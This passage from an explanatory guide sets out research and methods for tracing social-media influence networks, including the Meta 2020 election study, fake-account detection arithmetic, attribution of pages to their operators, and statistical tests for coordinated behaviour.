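Newer fake accounts also mix with those people. For the same report, the security company Cyabra compared older bots, which mostly interacted with one another, with recent ones that leave AI-written comments under popular posts by journalists and influencers. When Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed a Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, it judged 22 per cent inauthentic. It described that share as far above normal, but it did not judge the other 78 per cent to be fake.

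### Who spread the posts of 49 deceptive networks

The best evidence on how much genuine accounts matter comes from Appel and colleagues' study of the 2020 US election. Outside researchers can usually see who reacted to a post but not who saw it. This study, a collaboration between academics and Meta, used Meta's records of what adults in the US saw on Facebook and Instagram from 26 June 2020 to 15 February 2021. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the academics had the final say over the text.

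The study covers 49 networks that Meta removed for deceiving people about who was behind them. Meta classed 13 as coordinated inauthentic behaviour and 36 as financially motivated operations, which usually tried to draw people to websites that earned money from clicks. The networks ran 4,101 Facebook accounts, pages and groups, which published or reshared 81,729 posts. Both kinds of network posted most often about politics and social issues.

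Appel and colleagues found that the networks reached at least 37.3 million people on Facebook, about 15 per cent of its adult US users, and 3 million on Instagram. Some people saw a lot of this material, but most saw little. Among survey participants who saw any of it in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 per cent of the political content they saw on Facebook. A view could be very brief, because Facebook counts one when a post has been visible for more than a quarter of a second.

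Three of the 49 networks accounted for over 70 per cent of all the people reached. At the other end, eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook. The researchers separated direct exposure, when someone saw a post from a network's own account, from indirect exposure, when someone saw it because an unaffiliated account had reshared it. Their figures allow a comparison of the three largest networks with one that relied on its own accounts:

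| Network on Facebook | People reached directly | People reached in all | Reached only through unaffiliated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.27 million | 13.40 million | 91% |
| Kosovo group with a hijacked comedy page | 3.64 million | 10.46 million | 65% |
| Another financially motivated network (number 34) | 0.47 million | 9.65 million | 95% |
| A network with little resharing (number 29) | 2.26 million | 2.41 million | 6% |

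Rally Forge, the clearest case, ran 513 Facebook advertisements during the study period. According to Meta's public figures, it spent about $1.15 million on advertising, possibly over a longer period. Even so, about nine in ten of the people it reached saw its posts only because someone outside the network had passed them on.

Only 5.67 per cent of the people who saw network posts on Facebook reshared any, but that is about 2.1 million people, or roughly 500 for every account the networks ran. A perfect check for fake accounts would flag the 4,101 network accounts but almost none of the people who reshared their posts.

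Meta told the academics little about how it decided which accounts belonged to a network, and any fakes it missed would make genuine people's share of the spreading look too large. Missed fakes would probably not overturn the result, because even if hundreds of thousands of the 2.1 million resharers were fake, most would still be genuine. The total reach is too low because Meta had not kept all the data, may have missed some networks altogether, and left out networks' comments, which Rally Forge used often. The study also took place before image generators were common, so it measures the spread of deceptive posts rather than synthetic ones.

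A campaign doesn't always need amplifiers to reach many people, so an analyst has to check each case. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, one network reached 2.8 million people directly, or 95 per cent of everyone the networks reached there. The fourth network in the table reached more than two million people on Facebook with little help from amplifiers.

In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*, Jennifer Pan, the study's senior corresponding author, says that for platforms "it doesn't seem sufficient to just focus on the networks themselves". She thinks researchers also need to learn why some users share the posts, and whether they would stop if they knew the source was after money.

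#### Did the feed or the posts change anything?

Appel and colleagues also used experiments from the wider project, in which researchers randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to different feeds. One group saw no reshares, another saw posts in chronological order, and a third saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. People in the first two groups saw and engaged with less content from the networks, but they also used Facebook less overall. Too few participants had seen any network posts to tell whether the drop was larger than their reduced use of Facebook would explain. The experiments are consistent with reshares and ranking helping the networks, but they don't measure how much.

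The evidence on beliefs is weaker still. Only the Kosovo network and one from North Macedonia had reached enough survey participants for a comparison. At first, people who had seen or engaged with these networks' posts seemed worse at telling true claims from false ones, and tended to click on more partisan news. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers compared them with people who had similar backgrounds, politics and habits.

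The researchers warn against reading the results as evidence either that the posts changed minds or that they didn't. People who distrust the media and approve of Donald Trump were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian network's posts and to doubt the election, and other traits like these may have gone unmeasured.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A post has 20,000 reactions, each from a different account, and 400 of those accounts are fake. A detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of real users, which would be very good in practice. The second column applies the same detector to a post whose owner bought most of its reactions.

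| | Mostly real reactions | Mostly bought reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 400 | 18,000 |
| Real users | 19,600 | 2,000 |
| Fakes the detector flags | 360 | 16,200 |
| Real users it flags by mistake | 196 | 20 |
| Reactions left after removing every flagged account | 19,444 (97%) | 3,780 (19%) |

For the post with mostly real reactions, the detector flags 556 accounts, but 196 of them, more than a third, belong to real people. Removing all 556 leaves 97 per cent of the reactions. A perfect detector would still leave 98 per cent, so better software would spare the 196 people but would hardly change the post's reach. For the post with mostly bought reactions, the same detector removes four-fifths of the reactions and makes few mistakes.

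An analyst can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much of the engagement is fake without accusing anyone:

share that is fake = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the detector flagged 2.78 per cent of accounts, so the estimated share of fakes is (2.78 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 2 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.78 per cent of real users instead of 1 per cent, it would produce the same 556 flags on a post with no fakes. The analyst should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on accounts known to be real, preferably ones that post about the same topic.

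Calling real people bots also harms public debate. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined viral claims that strikes on data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots, including claims about Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Graphika, which analyses social networks, found no notable decline. Operators could have run bots from elsewhere, so this does not prove that every account was genuine, but it provides no evidence that much of these movements' online support had come from those data centres.

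### When removing fake accounts does work

The case for account checks is stronger than the worked example suggests, because the example treats all accounts as equally important. A seed account matters far more than an account that later likes its post. Every indirect view of Rally Forge's posts began with a post from one of its own accounts. If Meta had removed those accounts before anyone reshared their posts, 12.1 million people would not have seen the posts through resharers.

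Platforms still find such accounts. The Greek news site Skai.gr reported that in August 2026 Meta exposed an Iranian operation that used dozens of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts to pose as Americans, and AI to make political content and memes (*Meta*, 2026). Schneider and colleagues' result with only three actions is encouraging because a new seed account has little history to examine.

How much removal achieves depends on how quickly it happens. Schneider and colleagues note that on a platform such as Twitter, a post can get half of its attention within 24 minutes. Platforms had removed only about half of the test purchasers' fake accounts after five weeks, and some of the 49 networks stayed up for as long as a year after the election. Late removal can still prevent the next post, but it does little about one that has already spread, because any copies or screenshots made by real people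 stay online.

For that reason, an analyst should check the accounts in the order in which they posted. The analyst should fully check the profile, timing, content and network of the first account to publish a post and the first few to reshare it. For the thousands of accounts that reacted later, it is usually enough to estimate what proportion are fake.

Some campaigns can pass even an early check. In some, a real person runs the seed account, as with the man in Sri Lanka who ran the "Great British People" page. Software that looks for automation or for trolls' habits may find nothing odd about someone who posts videos from a single page at ordinary hours. A hijacked page can also pass, because its early history is genuine. In Schneider and colleagues' simulations, the detector became less reliable as the genuine part of an account's history grew. For hijacked pages, a sudden change of name,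 language or subject is better evidence than an overall score.

In the second case, the owner runs the page openly. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hundreds of the fake accounts from their test following Facebook pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources. Facebook had labelled one of these pages "China state-controlled media", so it had no false identity to uncover. The fake followers do not show who paid for them, because commercial bots also follow accounts unconnected to their customers.

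In the third, the organiser hires real people to appear on camera, as the YouTube business that Semafor described hired actors. The actors have real faces and may have genuine accounts, but neither fact shows who wrote the script or paid for it.

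## Tracing the posts to the people who run them

When most reactions to a post come from real people, tracing the accounts that reacted mainly identifies its audience. To find the organiser, an analyst has to start from the post itself. The analyst usually saves the post first, then searches for copies of its words and pictures, reads the platform's records about the account that posted it, compares posting hours, and follows links and payments. The analyst then states how sure they are of each finding.

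### Save the post first

Organisers often delete or change posts and other material once somebody asks about them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes a man in Pakistan who posted anti-Muslim videos for British viewers and deleted many of the posts after reporters contacted him. BuzzFeed News' earlier *These “Canadian” Websites and Facebook Pages Are Actually Run From Overseas* describes how the people running two Facebook pages tried to hide the pages' foreign origins after a reporter got in touch.

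Evidence also disappears without any contact. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anti-Ukraine Facebook network targeting UK voters on left and right* (2024) notes that ads without a political label drop out of Meta's public ad library when they finish running. Platforms also remove evidence when they take down accounts. On 13 November 2026, one day after researchers published a report on a network aimed at Canadians, TikTok said it had taken down accounts in the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

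The analyst should therefore save everything before writing to a page or reporting it, including the exact caption, the image or video file, the time of posting, the first comments, any advertisements, and the page's location and name history. The page's web address and ID number matter more than its name. The man in Pakistan ran a page called "Britain Today" with 192,000 followers. That same month, Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reported that the BBC had used Meta's transparency tools to trace a page called "Britain Today" to Sri Lanka. These may be two pages with the same name or one page with managers in both countries, and comparing the ID numbers would show which.

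### Search for copies

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the Bureau found the Sri Lankan network in 2025 through snowball sampling. They started with a few Facebook pages that had turned up during monitoring of hate speech against migrants. They looked for other pages that followed these, commented on their posts or shared group administrators with them, then repeated the search from each new page. By 8 November they had found 89 pages and 39 groups, all confirmed by hand.

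Some clues were weak, such as the phrase "proud to be British", which many sincere people also write. It was more revealing that pages wrote "fallow" for "follow", ran near-identical advertisements, gave UK addresses that mostly belonged to unrelated businesses, and described themselves as "gaming video creators" while posting about migration.

The strength of a clue depends on how much more common it is inside the network than outside. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of a network's pages call themselves gaming creators, against 2 per cent of other patriotic pages, and that 10 per cent write "fallow", against 0.1 per cent. The first clue multiplies the odds that a page belongs to the network by 20 and the second by 100, so together they multiply the odds by 2,000. If only 1 in 1,000 patriotic pages belongs to the network, the odds for a page with both clues are about two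 to one, which means that about one in three such pages would still be outside the network. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the clues are unrelated among pages outside the network, which may not be true.

Pages can also look alike without having the same owner, possibly because their owners took the same course. The influencer at the centre of the Sri Lankan network runs paid courses on earning money from Facebook, and Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* links the 128 pages and groups to him and his students together. DeSmog could not establish who was responsible for 13 pages and groups that posted AI-made images about British fuel. At least four had managers in Sri Lanka, the others shared much of the same content, and the influencer had shown one of them on screen in a tutorial, but he denied being responsible.

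Finding the original video can expose a fake more conclusively than looking for AI errors. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a report from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes an Instagram video in which an American content creator seems to discuss Canadian job losses. Her original TikTok video was about dating. The operators had taken its first 21 seconds, looped them for 200 seconds, added an AI voice and redrawn her mouth. Steel's team compared the two clips on a scale where 1 means identical, and her hair scored 0.90, her eyes 0.84 and her mouth 0.61.

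The team then searched TikTok and Instagram for the same format, titles, captions and typos. They found 293 accounts, which had posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million plays between 7 August and 4 November 2026. People whose faces are stolen can also supply leads. Serapio (2026) reports in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* that one Canadian commentator learned of the fakes when followers sent him videos of himself.

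Operators can also copy whole stories. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 pages that reused one story template for different public figures, including politicians from opposing parties. The operators created and renamed pages in synchronised batches. Batch renaming may remain a useful clue for longer than typos, because AI tools now write clean English for people who don't speak it.

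### Read the platform's own records

Facebook's "Page transparency" feature shows the countries of the accounts that manage a page. *Revealed*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, used it on 11 pages that posted invented heart-warming stories about politicians. One story, which drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions, claimed that Nigel Farage had saved a dog shelter. Ten of the pages listed at least one manager in Vietnam, sometimes alongside one in the US or Hong Kong, and the eleventh showed no location. Full Fact said it could not verify these locations independently and that the managers had not replied.

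A page's history can matter as much as its location. The network ISD described included the page of a Mexican church that had abruptly switched to AI-made anti-migrant posts. One business told DeSmog that hackers had turned its page into "Lovely UK". The creator of such a page may be a victim, so the analyst should find out who has run it since the change.

Since November 2025, X has shown similar details, including the country where an account is based, the date it joined and its username changes (Human Rights Watch, *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety*, 2025). Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) found a pro-Trump account with over 50,000 followers that appeared to be in Nigeria, and one called @American that appeared to be in Pakistan.

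Some of these labels were wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the verified account of Hank Green, an American author, was labeled as being in Japan. Travel can cause such errors, and so can a VPN, which routes a person's connection through another country. Social Media Today reported that X's head of product also blamed an older database and devices that connected through another region's servers. A false claim spread that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel. The department replied that screenshots are easy to forge, so an analyst should check the live record instead of trusting a screenshot.

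The labels seem to affect the accounts they expose. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) used an AI model to identify the countries that accounts referred to. A check of 200 samples with a stronger model put the first model's precision at 0.835. At that rate, about one country in six would be wrong, so an analyst who automates the comparison with location labels should check each mismatch by hand. Human Rights Watch warns that the labels also put users at risk from repressive governments, so an analyst should have other evidence that an account belongs to a campaign before publishing its country.

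### Compare posting hours

People who run accounts as a job often post during office hours. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported on a network of fake accounts whose 457 posts over four days fell mainly between 9 am and 7 pm Beijing time, with a gap from noon to 1 pm. The lunchtime gap is the most useful detail because it is harder to explain by chance than a quiet night.

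To run this test, an analyst converts every posting time to one time zone, counts the posts in each hour and looks for the quiet stretch. Suppose a network goes quiet between 16:00 and 23:00 Universal Time. That is midnight to 7 am in Beijing, 11 pm to 6 am in Hanoi, and 9.30 pm to 4.30 am in Delhi. In Toronto in October it is noon to 7 pm, when most people are awake. The test makes Toronto unlikely but cannot separate Beijing from Hanoi, and scheduled posts make it less reliable still.

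Steel's team reached a similar position. Posting and registration times in the "Stolen Faces" network did not fit North American time zones, and activity fell during the night in East and Southeast Asia. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, the team's only lead on a country. Serapio's news story misreported the region as "east or south Asia", which includes India but not Vietnam, so analysts should take locations from the original report.

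### Follow the links and the money

The pages Full Fact investigated often linked in their comments to websites that carried longer versions of the fake stories beside advertisements. Some of those sites mentioned Vietnam in their terms and conditions, which supported the location records. The pages had also bought more than 60 Facebook advertisements aimed at the UK, which reached an estimated 220,000 accounts. Many of these advertisements showed Farage with an invitation such as "If you still stand by this man, press here".

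In the Sri Lankan case, the strongest evidence linking the organiser to the network came from his own words. His training videos featured pages from the network. On the day of a large anti-migrant rally in London, he posted on his personal Facebook profile, asking collaborators managing the "UK pages" how many people they were reaching.

Contact details are less dependable. The Bureau's 2024 investigation covered six pages with managers in Nigeria, and one page shared a phone number with a Nigerian man who had worked for a company in Belgrade, which was a useful lead. But on the pages DeSmog investigated, some of the UK phone numbers and addresses belonged to people and businesses that told DeSmog they had never agreed to their use.

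Website records can also mislead. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, 11 of 14 domains appeared to come from California because they used Cloudflare, a company that delivers other people's websites through its own servers. Several of the sites showed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses, so an analyst elsewhere would have seen harmless pages.

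Some organisers also buy ready-made accounts. Graphika's *PuppetMaster* traced Facebook accounts used by Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, to a seller that it placed in Bangladesh with high confidence. Investigators who traced the accounts only as far as the seller would have blamed the wrong country.

### Profit or politics

Payment records would often show an operator's motive, but outsiders rarely see them. NewsGuard notes that TikTok, like most large platforms, does not disclose which accounts earn money. Meta did not tell Full Fact whether it had paid the pages managed from Vietnam. Analysts therefore have to infer the motive, and the wording of a post is a poor guide to it.

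One AI clip from the Sri Lankan network urged viewers to "share if you want Britain to put its OWN PEOPLE before foreigners". "Great British People", the page the BBC investigated in May 2026, told viewers to "share if you agree", according to First News' *Do you think you spot AI content easier than your parents do?* (2026). A sincere activist or a foreign government could have used either line. ISD judged the Sri Lankan operation commercial because its organiser taught people to earn money from Facebook and told them political subjects go viral fastest. Some creators admitted to the BBC they mainly wanted engagement and advertising income.

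Operators may not agree with what they post. The man in Pakistan earned about $1,500 a month from one anti-Muslim page, and he also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. He said his English was too poor to understand the videos, but the reporters thought he was unlikely to have missed what the pictures showed.

Investigators have drawn opposite conclusions from networks that post on both sides of an issue. ISD took the Sri Lankan network's occasional pro-immigration posts as a further sign that its motive was money. Of the six pages run from Nigeria, four pushed far-right views and two pushed far-left ones. A researcher told the Bureau that promoting opposite narratives was "classic" and that he had often seen it in Russian operations, though he added that other actors may do the same. Posting on both sides therefore doesn't show whether a network's motive is profit or politics.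 The criticism of Ukraine on all six pages is better evidence of a political aim, because the pages otherwise posted almost entirely about Britain.

The people who run accounts may also have different goals from the people who pay them. In 2020, Facebook said that people with links to the Internet Research Agency had recruited Ghanaians and Nigerians for a network aimed at US voters. Workers like these could be motivated by wages while their sponsors want to influence an election, and location records would reveal only the workers.

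"Stolen Faces" is the hardest case, and Steel's team leaves its purpose open. It had no visible way to make money, and 71 per cent of its views came from videos about the US-Canada trade war. Its most viewed story, with 5.1 million views, was an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump. This looks political, but one account made the same creator say in one video that Canada's economy was collapsing and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States.

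Evidence about who runs a group, and why, sometimes emerges later. PoliticsHome, a British political news site, reported on Facebook groups supporting the Restore Britain party whose administrators appeared to be in Asia. Some of the groups later changed their names and pictures to sell streaming devices. A group's name history is therefore worth checking again months after the first investigation. Most of the deceptive networks in the 2020 US election study were run for money, but that does not establish the motive in a particular case.

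### What AI detection adds

A missing AI label is almost no evidence that a video is real. TikTok labelled only 4 per cent of the "Stolen Faces" videos that used real creators' footage, and the network disclosed the use of AI in none of its videos. ISD found no labels on the Sri Lankan network's realistic AI images, although Facebook's policy calls for them. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) reports that Vietnam enacted a law in March 2026 requiring companies to label AI-generated content. The network that Lavigne and colleagues studied, which was run largely from Vietnam, had its busiest day about two months later, with 3,919 posts.

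Newer checks are useful but narrow. Some of Full Fact's images carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to content from its AI tools. The watermark is strong evidence that an image came from those tools, but an image without it may still be synthetic. The deepfake-detection tool that TikTok launched worldwide in November is for public figures, according to CTV News' *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). TikTok's public checker covers content made with the company's own AI tools, according to NetNewsLedger's *TikTok rolls out likeness alerts and an AI-content checker* (2026).

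Even a perfect detector of synthetic content would not show whether a post belongs to a campaign. The Sri Lankan network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, was a video from a real rally, so the detector would not flag it. It would also miss the Pakistani page's real footage of Sadiq Khan at a public iftar, which the page captioned as a "colonisation event". And it would flag huge numbers of jokes, illustrations and shop advertisements unrelated to any campaign.

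Bad detection can also discredit real evidence. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes an X account that wrongly accused the *New York Times* of publishing a "fabricated" photograph of a crowd in Tehran. Evidence of AI generation is more useful for linking posts to one another, for example when six videos with different scripts all come from one stolen clip.

### State how sure each finding is

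*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) divides attribution into four levels. Tactical attribution identifies traces, such as a reused caption. Operational attribution groups those traces into one operation. Strategic attribution connects the operation to an operator or sponsor, and political or legal attribution assesses responsibility and how to respond. An analyst can be sure of one level and unsure of the next, as the four networks show:

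| Network | Size | Do the accounts belong together? | Where are the operators? | Who are they, and what do they want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan pages (ISD) | 128 pages and groups, 1.6 million followers | Strong evidence: shared errors, advertisements and administrators | Sri Lanka, though not confirmed for every page | An influencer and his students; money |
| "Great British People" and related pages (Daily FT, on the BBC) | Not given | The BBC found the accounts interconnected | Sri Lanka, the US, Vietnam, the Maldives and elsewhere | Several creators; some admitted wanting advertising income |
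| News pages (Lavigne and colleagues) | 340 pages, 355,296 posts, over 95 million reactions, comments and shares | Strong evidence: batch renaming and shared templates | Largely Vietnam | No named operator; advertising income |
| "Stolen Faces" (Steel) | 293 accounts, 3,201 videos, 22.1 million plays | Strong evidence: shared format, captions and typos | Almost certainly outside North America; weak lead to China | Unknown |

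For "Stolen Faces", it would be fair to state with high confidence that the accounts form one network and that its operators are outside North America, and with low confidence that they are in China, without judging their motive. Calling the network "a Chinese influence operation" would present the least certain finding as the main conclusion.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* also separates confidence from severity. A weak suspicion may justify urgent monitoring if the threat is serious, while even a near-certain finding about a trivial campaign may need only a note on file.

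Its framework also requires alternative explanations, and one to consider every time is that there are two operations. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) found separate networks targeting the same Philippine Facebook pages. The domestic one accused left-wing activists of being communist insurgents. An analyst who attributed every hostile comment on those pages to one organiser might have blamed a foreign government for a domestic campaign, or the reverse.

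In *Celebrity slop*, the journalist Craig Silverman (2025) described a loose network of hoax pages that appeared to be based mainly in Vietnam. The 11 pages that Full Fact identified, the 340 that Lavigne and colleagues traced and the 750 that flooded Belgian feeds also appear to be linked to Vietnam. These groups may overlap, or they may belong to separate businesses that use the same methods. A shared country is not enough to treat them as one network, but a shared website, advertising account or administrator would be a good reason to investigate further.

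## Testing whether accounts act together

Ownership records often don't show whether several pages have the same organiser, but an analyst can then compare what the accounts do. Accounts that keep sharing the same obscure links or posting the same captions are probably connected, even if each looks ordinary on its own. Researchers map these similarities in a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose actions are more alike, or closer in time, than chance would explain.

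The test works best on seed accounts, because they post for a campaign many times. An unwitting amplifier who shared one post leaves only one action to compare.

### From posts to a network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that later researchers have built on. Slightly regrouped, it has eight steps:

1. Guess what the organisers would have to do repeatedly, such as pushing one website.
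2. Choose a trace that would record it, such as links, images, hashtags, reshares, comments, posting times or profile details.
3. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
4. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, and count how often each account used each item.
5. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
6. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
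7. Keep only the strongest similarities as links, and extract the clusters of accounts they join.
8. Read the posts in each cluster by hand.

For the fifth step, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this formula:

weight of an item = ln(1 + N ÷ n)

Each item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the table and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, a viral post that 800 of them shared has a weight of 0.81, and a link that only 10 shared has a weight of 4.62. The analyst multiplies each count by its item's weight.

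The sixth step often uses cosine similarity. It multiplies the two accounts' entries in each column, adds up the products, and adjusts for how much each account posted:

similarity = sum of the products ÷ (length of row A × length of row B)

The length of a row is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 0 means the accounts used none of the same items, and 1 means they used the same items in the same proportions.

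Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace each time:

| Trace | Minimum activity | Links kept | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names passed from one account to another | One name that another account had also used | All | 7,879 accounts, some of which seemed to be hijacking names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in one group for the protests and two against |
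| Order of hashtags before the 2018 US midterms | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | All identical sequences | 1,809 accounts; the largest group on one day had 404 |
| Retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% | Separate groups for and against the organisation |
| Half-hour periods in which accounts tweeted about cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Top 0.5% | Accounts talking up coin prices, along with much unrelated spam |

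### Three pairs of accounts

If each account used each item once and all items have equal weight, the cosine similarity of two accounts is the number of items they have in common divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Two seed accounts that each posted 10 items, 8 of them the same, score 8 ÷ √(10 × 10), or 0.80. Two strangers who each shared 50 items, with one viral post in common, score 1 ÷ 50, or 0.02. Two sincere members of a fan club who each shared 40 items, 30 of them the same, score 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

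The strangers are easy to rule out, but the fans score almost as high as the seed accounts, and no cut-off reliably separates those two groups. For example, seed accounts that shared only 7 of their 10 items would score 0.70, while keener fans who shared 34 of 40 would score 0.85.

Weighting rare items sometimes helps. The next table applies the formula to the same pairs among 1,000 accounts, with invented figures for how many accounts used each item:

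| Pair | Accounts that used each common item | Accounts that used each other item | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two seed accounts | 10 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Two strangers | 800 | 10 | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| Two members of a fan club of 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Two members of a fan club of 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The large fan club now looks much less suspicious, because many people share its favourite posts. The small one looks almost exactly like the seed accounts, and so could a village campaign group or a church choir's followers.

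People who answered only one prompt need separate treatment. Suppose 20,000 people share one "share if you agree" post. Any two of them who shared nothing else in the data score 1 ÷ √(1 × 1) = 1, a perfect match. The minimum-activity rule in the third step prevents this. Silva and colleagues drop accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts or fewer than ten different items, which removes anyone who only answered one prompt. But a loyal follower who shared twenty posts from the same page stays in and looks like a fan-club member.

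### Choosing a threshold

Keeping the top 0.5 or 1 per cent of similarities always leaves some links, even if no accounts are coordinating. For example, a 0.5 per cent cut-off applied to 100,000 weak similarities produces 500 "suspicious" links.

A fixed score is no safer, because busy accounts overlap by chance. Silva and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each pair with a null model, a simulated world in which people share at random. It keeps the accounts as busy and the items as popular as they really were, but shuffles who shared what. For each pair, they drew 100,000 random similarities at the same activity levels and calculated a p-value:

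p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) ÷ (1 + 100,000)

If 499 random similarities were at least as high as the real one, p would be about 0.005. In data from a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so chance was a poor explanation. The busier pair had a p-value above 0.9, so the shuffled data nearly always produced a similarity at least as high. By chance, two accounts with ten hashtag uses each typically scored about 0.2, while two with 500 uses each scored over 0.9.

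Testing many pairs of accounts produces false alarms even with a strict p-value threshold. A set of 1,000 accounts contains 499,500 pairs, so about 5,000 of them would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. An analyst who has found a few suspicious pairs should therefore ask whether the same accounts keep turning up together, and how many pairs the search covered.

The null model would not distinguish the fans from coordinated accounts either. Silva and colleagues note that it does not account for topics or communities, so shared interests can look like coordination. Comparing the accounts with other people who post about the same subject is a better check than comparing them with random sharing.

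### Adding the time of each action

Many methods link two accounts only if they did the same thing within a set period, called a time window. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues used this approach for links shared on Facebook around the 2018 and 2019 Italian elections. The reasoning, as quoted in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), is that different accounts often share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within the time window unless they coordinate.

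Accounts that repeatedly share the same links within seconds of each other are stronger evidence of coordination than a single match, which can easily happen by chance. Suppose 1,000 unconnected people each share a link at a random time during one day. The chance that any given pair does so within ten seconds of each other is about 1 in 4,300, but there are so many pairs that about 116 would match on average. If the same people also shared a second link at random times that day, the expected number of pairs matching within ten seconds on both links would be about 0.03. Real sharing is less random. A popular page's followers often see a new post at about the same time, so a prompt can set off a burst of genuine replies within minutes.

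Researchers have used time windows from one second to several weeks. Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, tested seven lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on reposts from 14 known campaigns. They judged each length by precision, the share of a cluster's members that belonged to the campaign. Short windows often produced clusters almost entirely of campaign accounts, and longer windows included more ordinary users.

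Short windows also missed some campaigns almost completely. Clusters dominated by campaign accounts appeared in over 80 per cent of short windows for the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, but in almost none for an Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones. Longer windows, however, produce more clusters to check. For one Chinese campaign, the average number rose from about 3 with ten-second windows to 576 with one-day windows.

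Overlapping the time windows made little difference, although Panayiotou and colleagues joined each window to the next before looking for clusters, which may have hidden part of the benefit. An analyst can therefore skip the overlap and instead try several window lengths, such as one minute, one hour and one day. A group that appears only in the one-day window needs much closer reading than one that appears in the one-minute window.

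Accounts can be coordinated without posting at the same time. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X, where several accounts posted the same wording and at least one posted it repeatedly. Its method can find a reused message even when the posts are far apart in time.

### Several traces, several platforms and change over time

An organiser may leave only faint evidence in any one trace. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) shows that detection can be easy, hard or impossible for any method, depending on the size of the group, the size of the surrounding population and the strength of the signal. Using M traces lowers the signal strength needed by a factor of √M, so four traces would halve it. Five seed accounts hidden among 50,000 commenters would be a hard case, so an analyst should compare the seed account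 with similar pages before trying to test everyone who replied.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, combined traces without forcing them all into one time window. They built a separate network for retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, then looked for groups that held together across all four. Within each network, two accounts gain a little weight whenever they use the same item:

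weight added = e^(−β × time gap) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β controls how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose β is 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts shared a link. Two that shared it a minute apart gain 0.09, and two that shared it an hour apart gain 0.00025. If 1,001 accounts had shared the link, the first pair would gain 0.0009. For each trace, Iannucci and colleagues pick the β that divides the network most clearly into groups.

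They also simulated organisers who took turns, with some accounts falling silent while others posted. Using one trace alone split the group in two, but adding a second joined it again. This matters for campaigns that rest old accounts and bring in new ones, as does the length of time the data cover. Pacheco and colleagues' largest group of hashtag users had 404 accounts on one day, but was part of a network of 1,175 over a longer period.

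Combining traces can also separate campaigns. When Pacheco and colleagues added shared links to the White Helmets retweets, they found distinct clusters, which suggested independent campaigns. An analyst who adds every kind of similarity into one score could miss such a division.

The same table can cover several platforms, with accounts from Facebook, TikTok and YouTube as rows, if its columns are items that can appear on all of them, such as web links, images or stolen video clips. Reposts won't work because they exist only within one platform. The analyst should match images and videos by their content, because each upload usually gets a new web address. Pacheco and colleagues did this for Hong Kong images by comparing their colours, which also caught copies with different brightness or cropping.

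### How accurate the tests are

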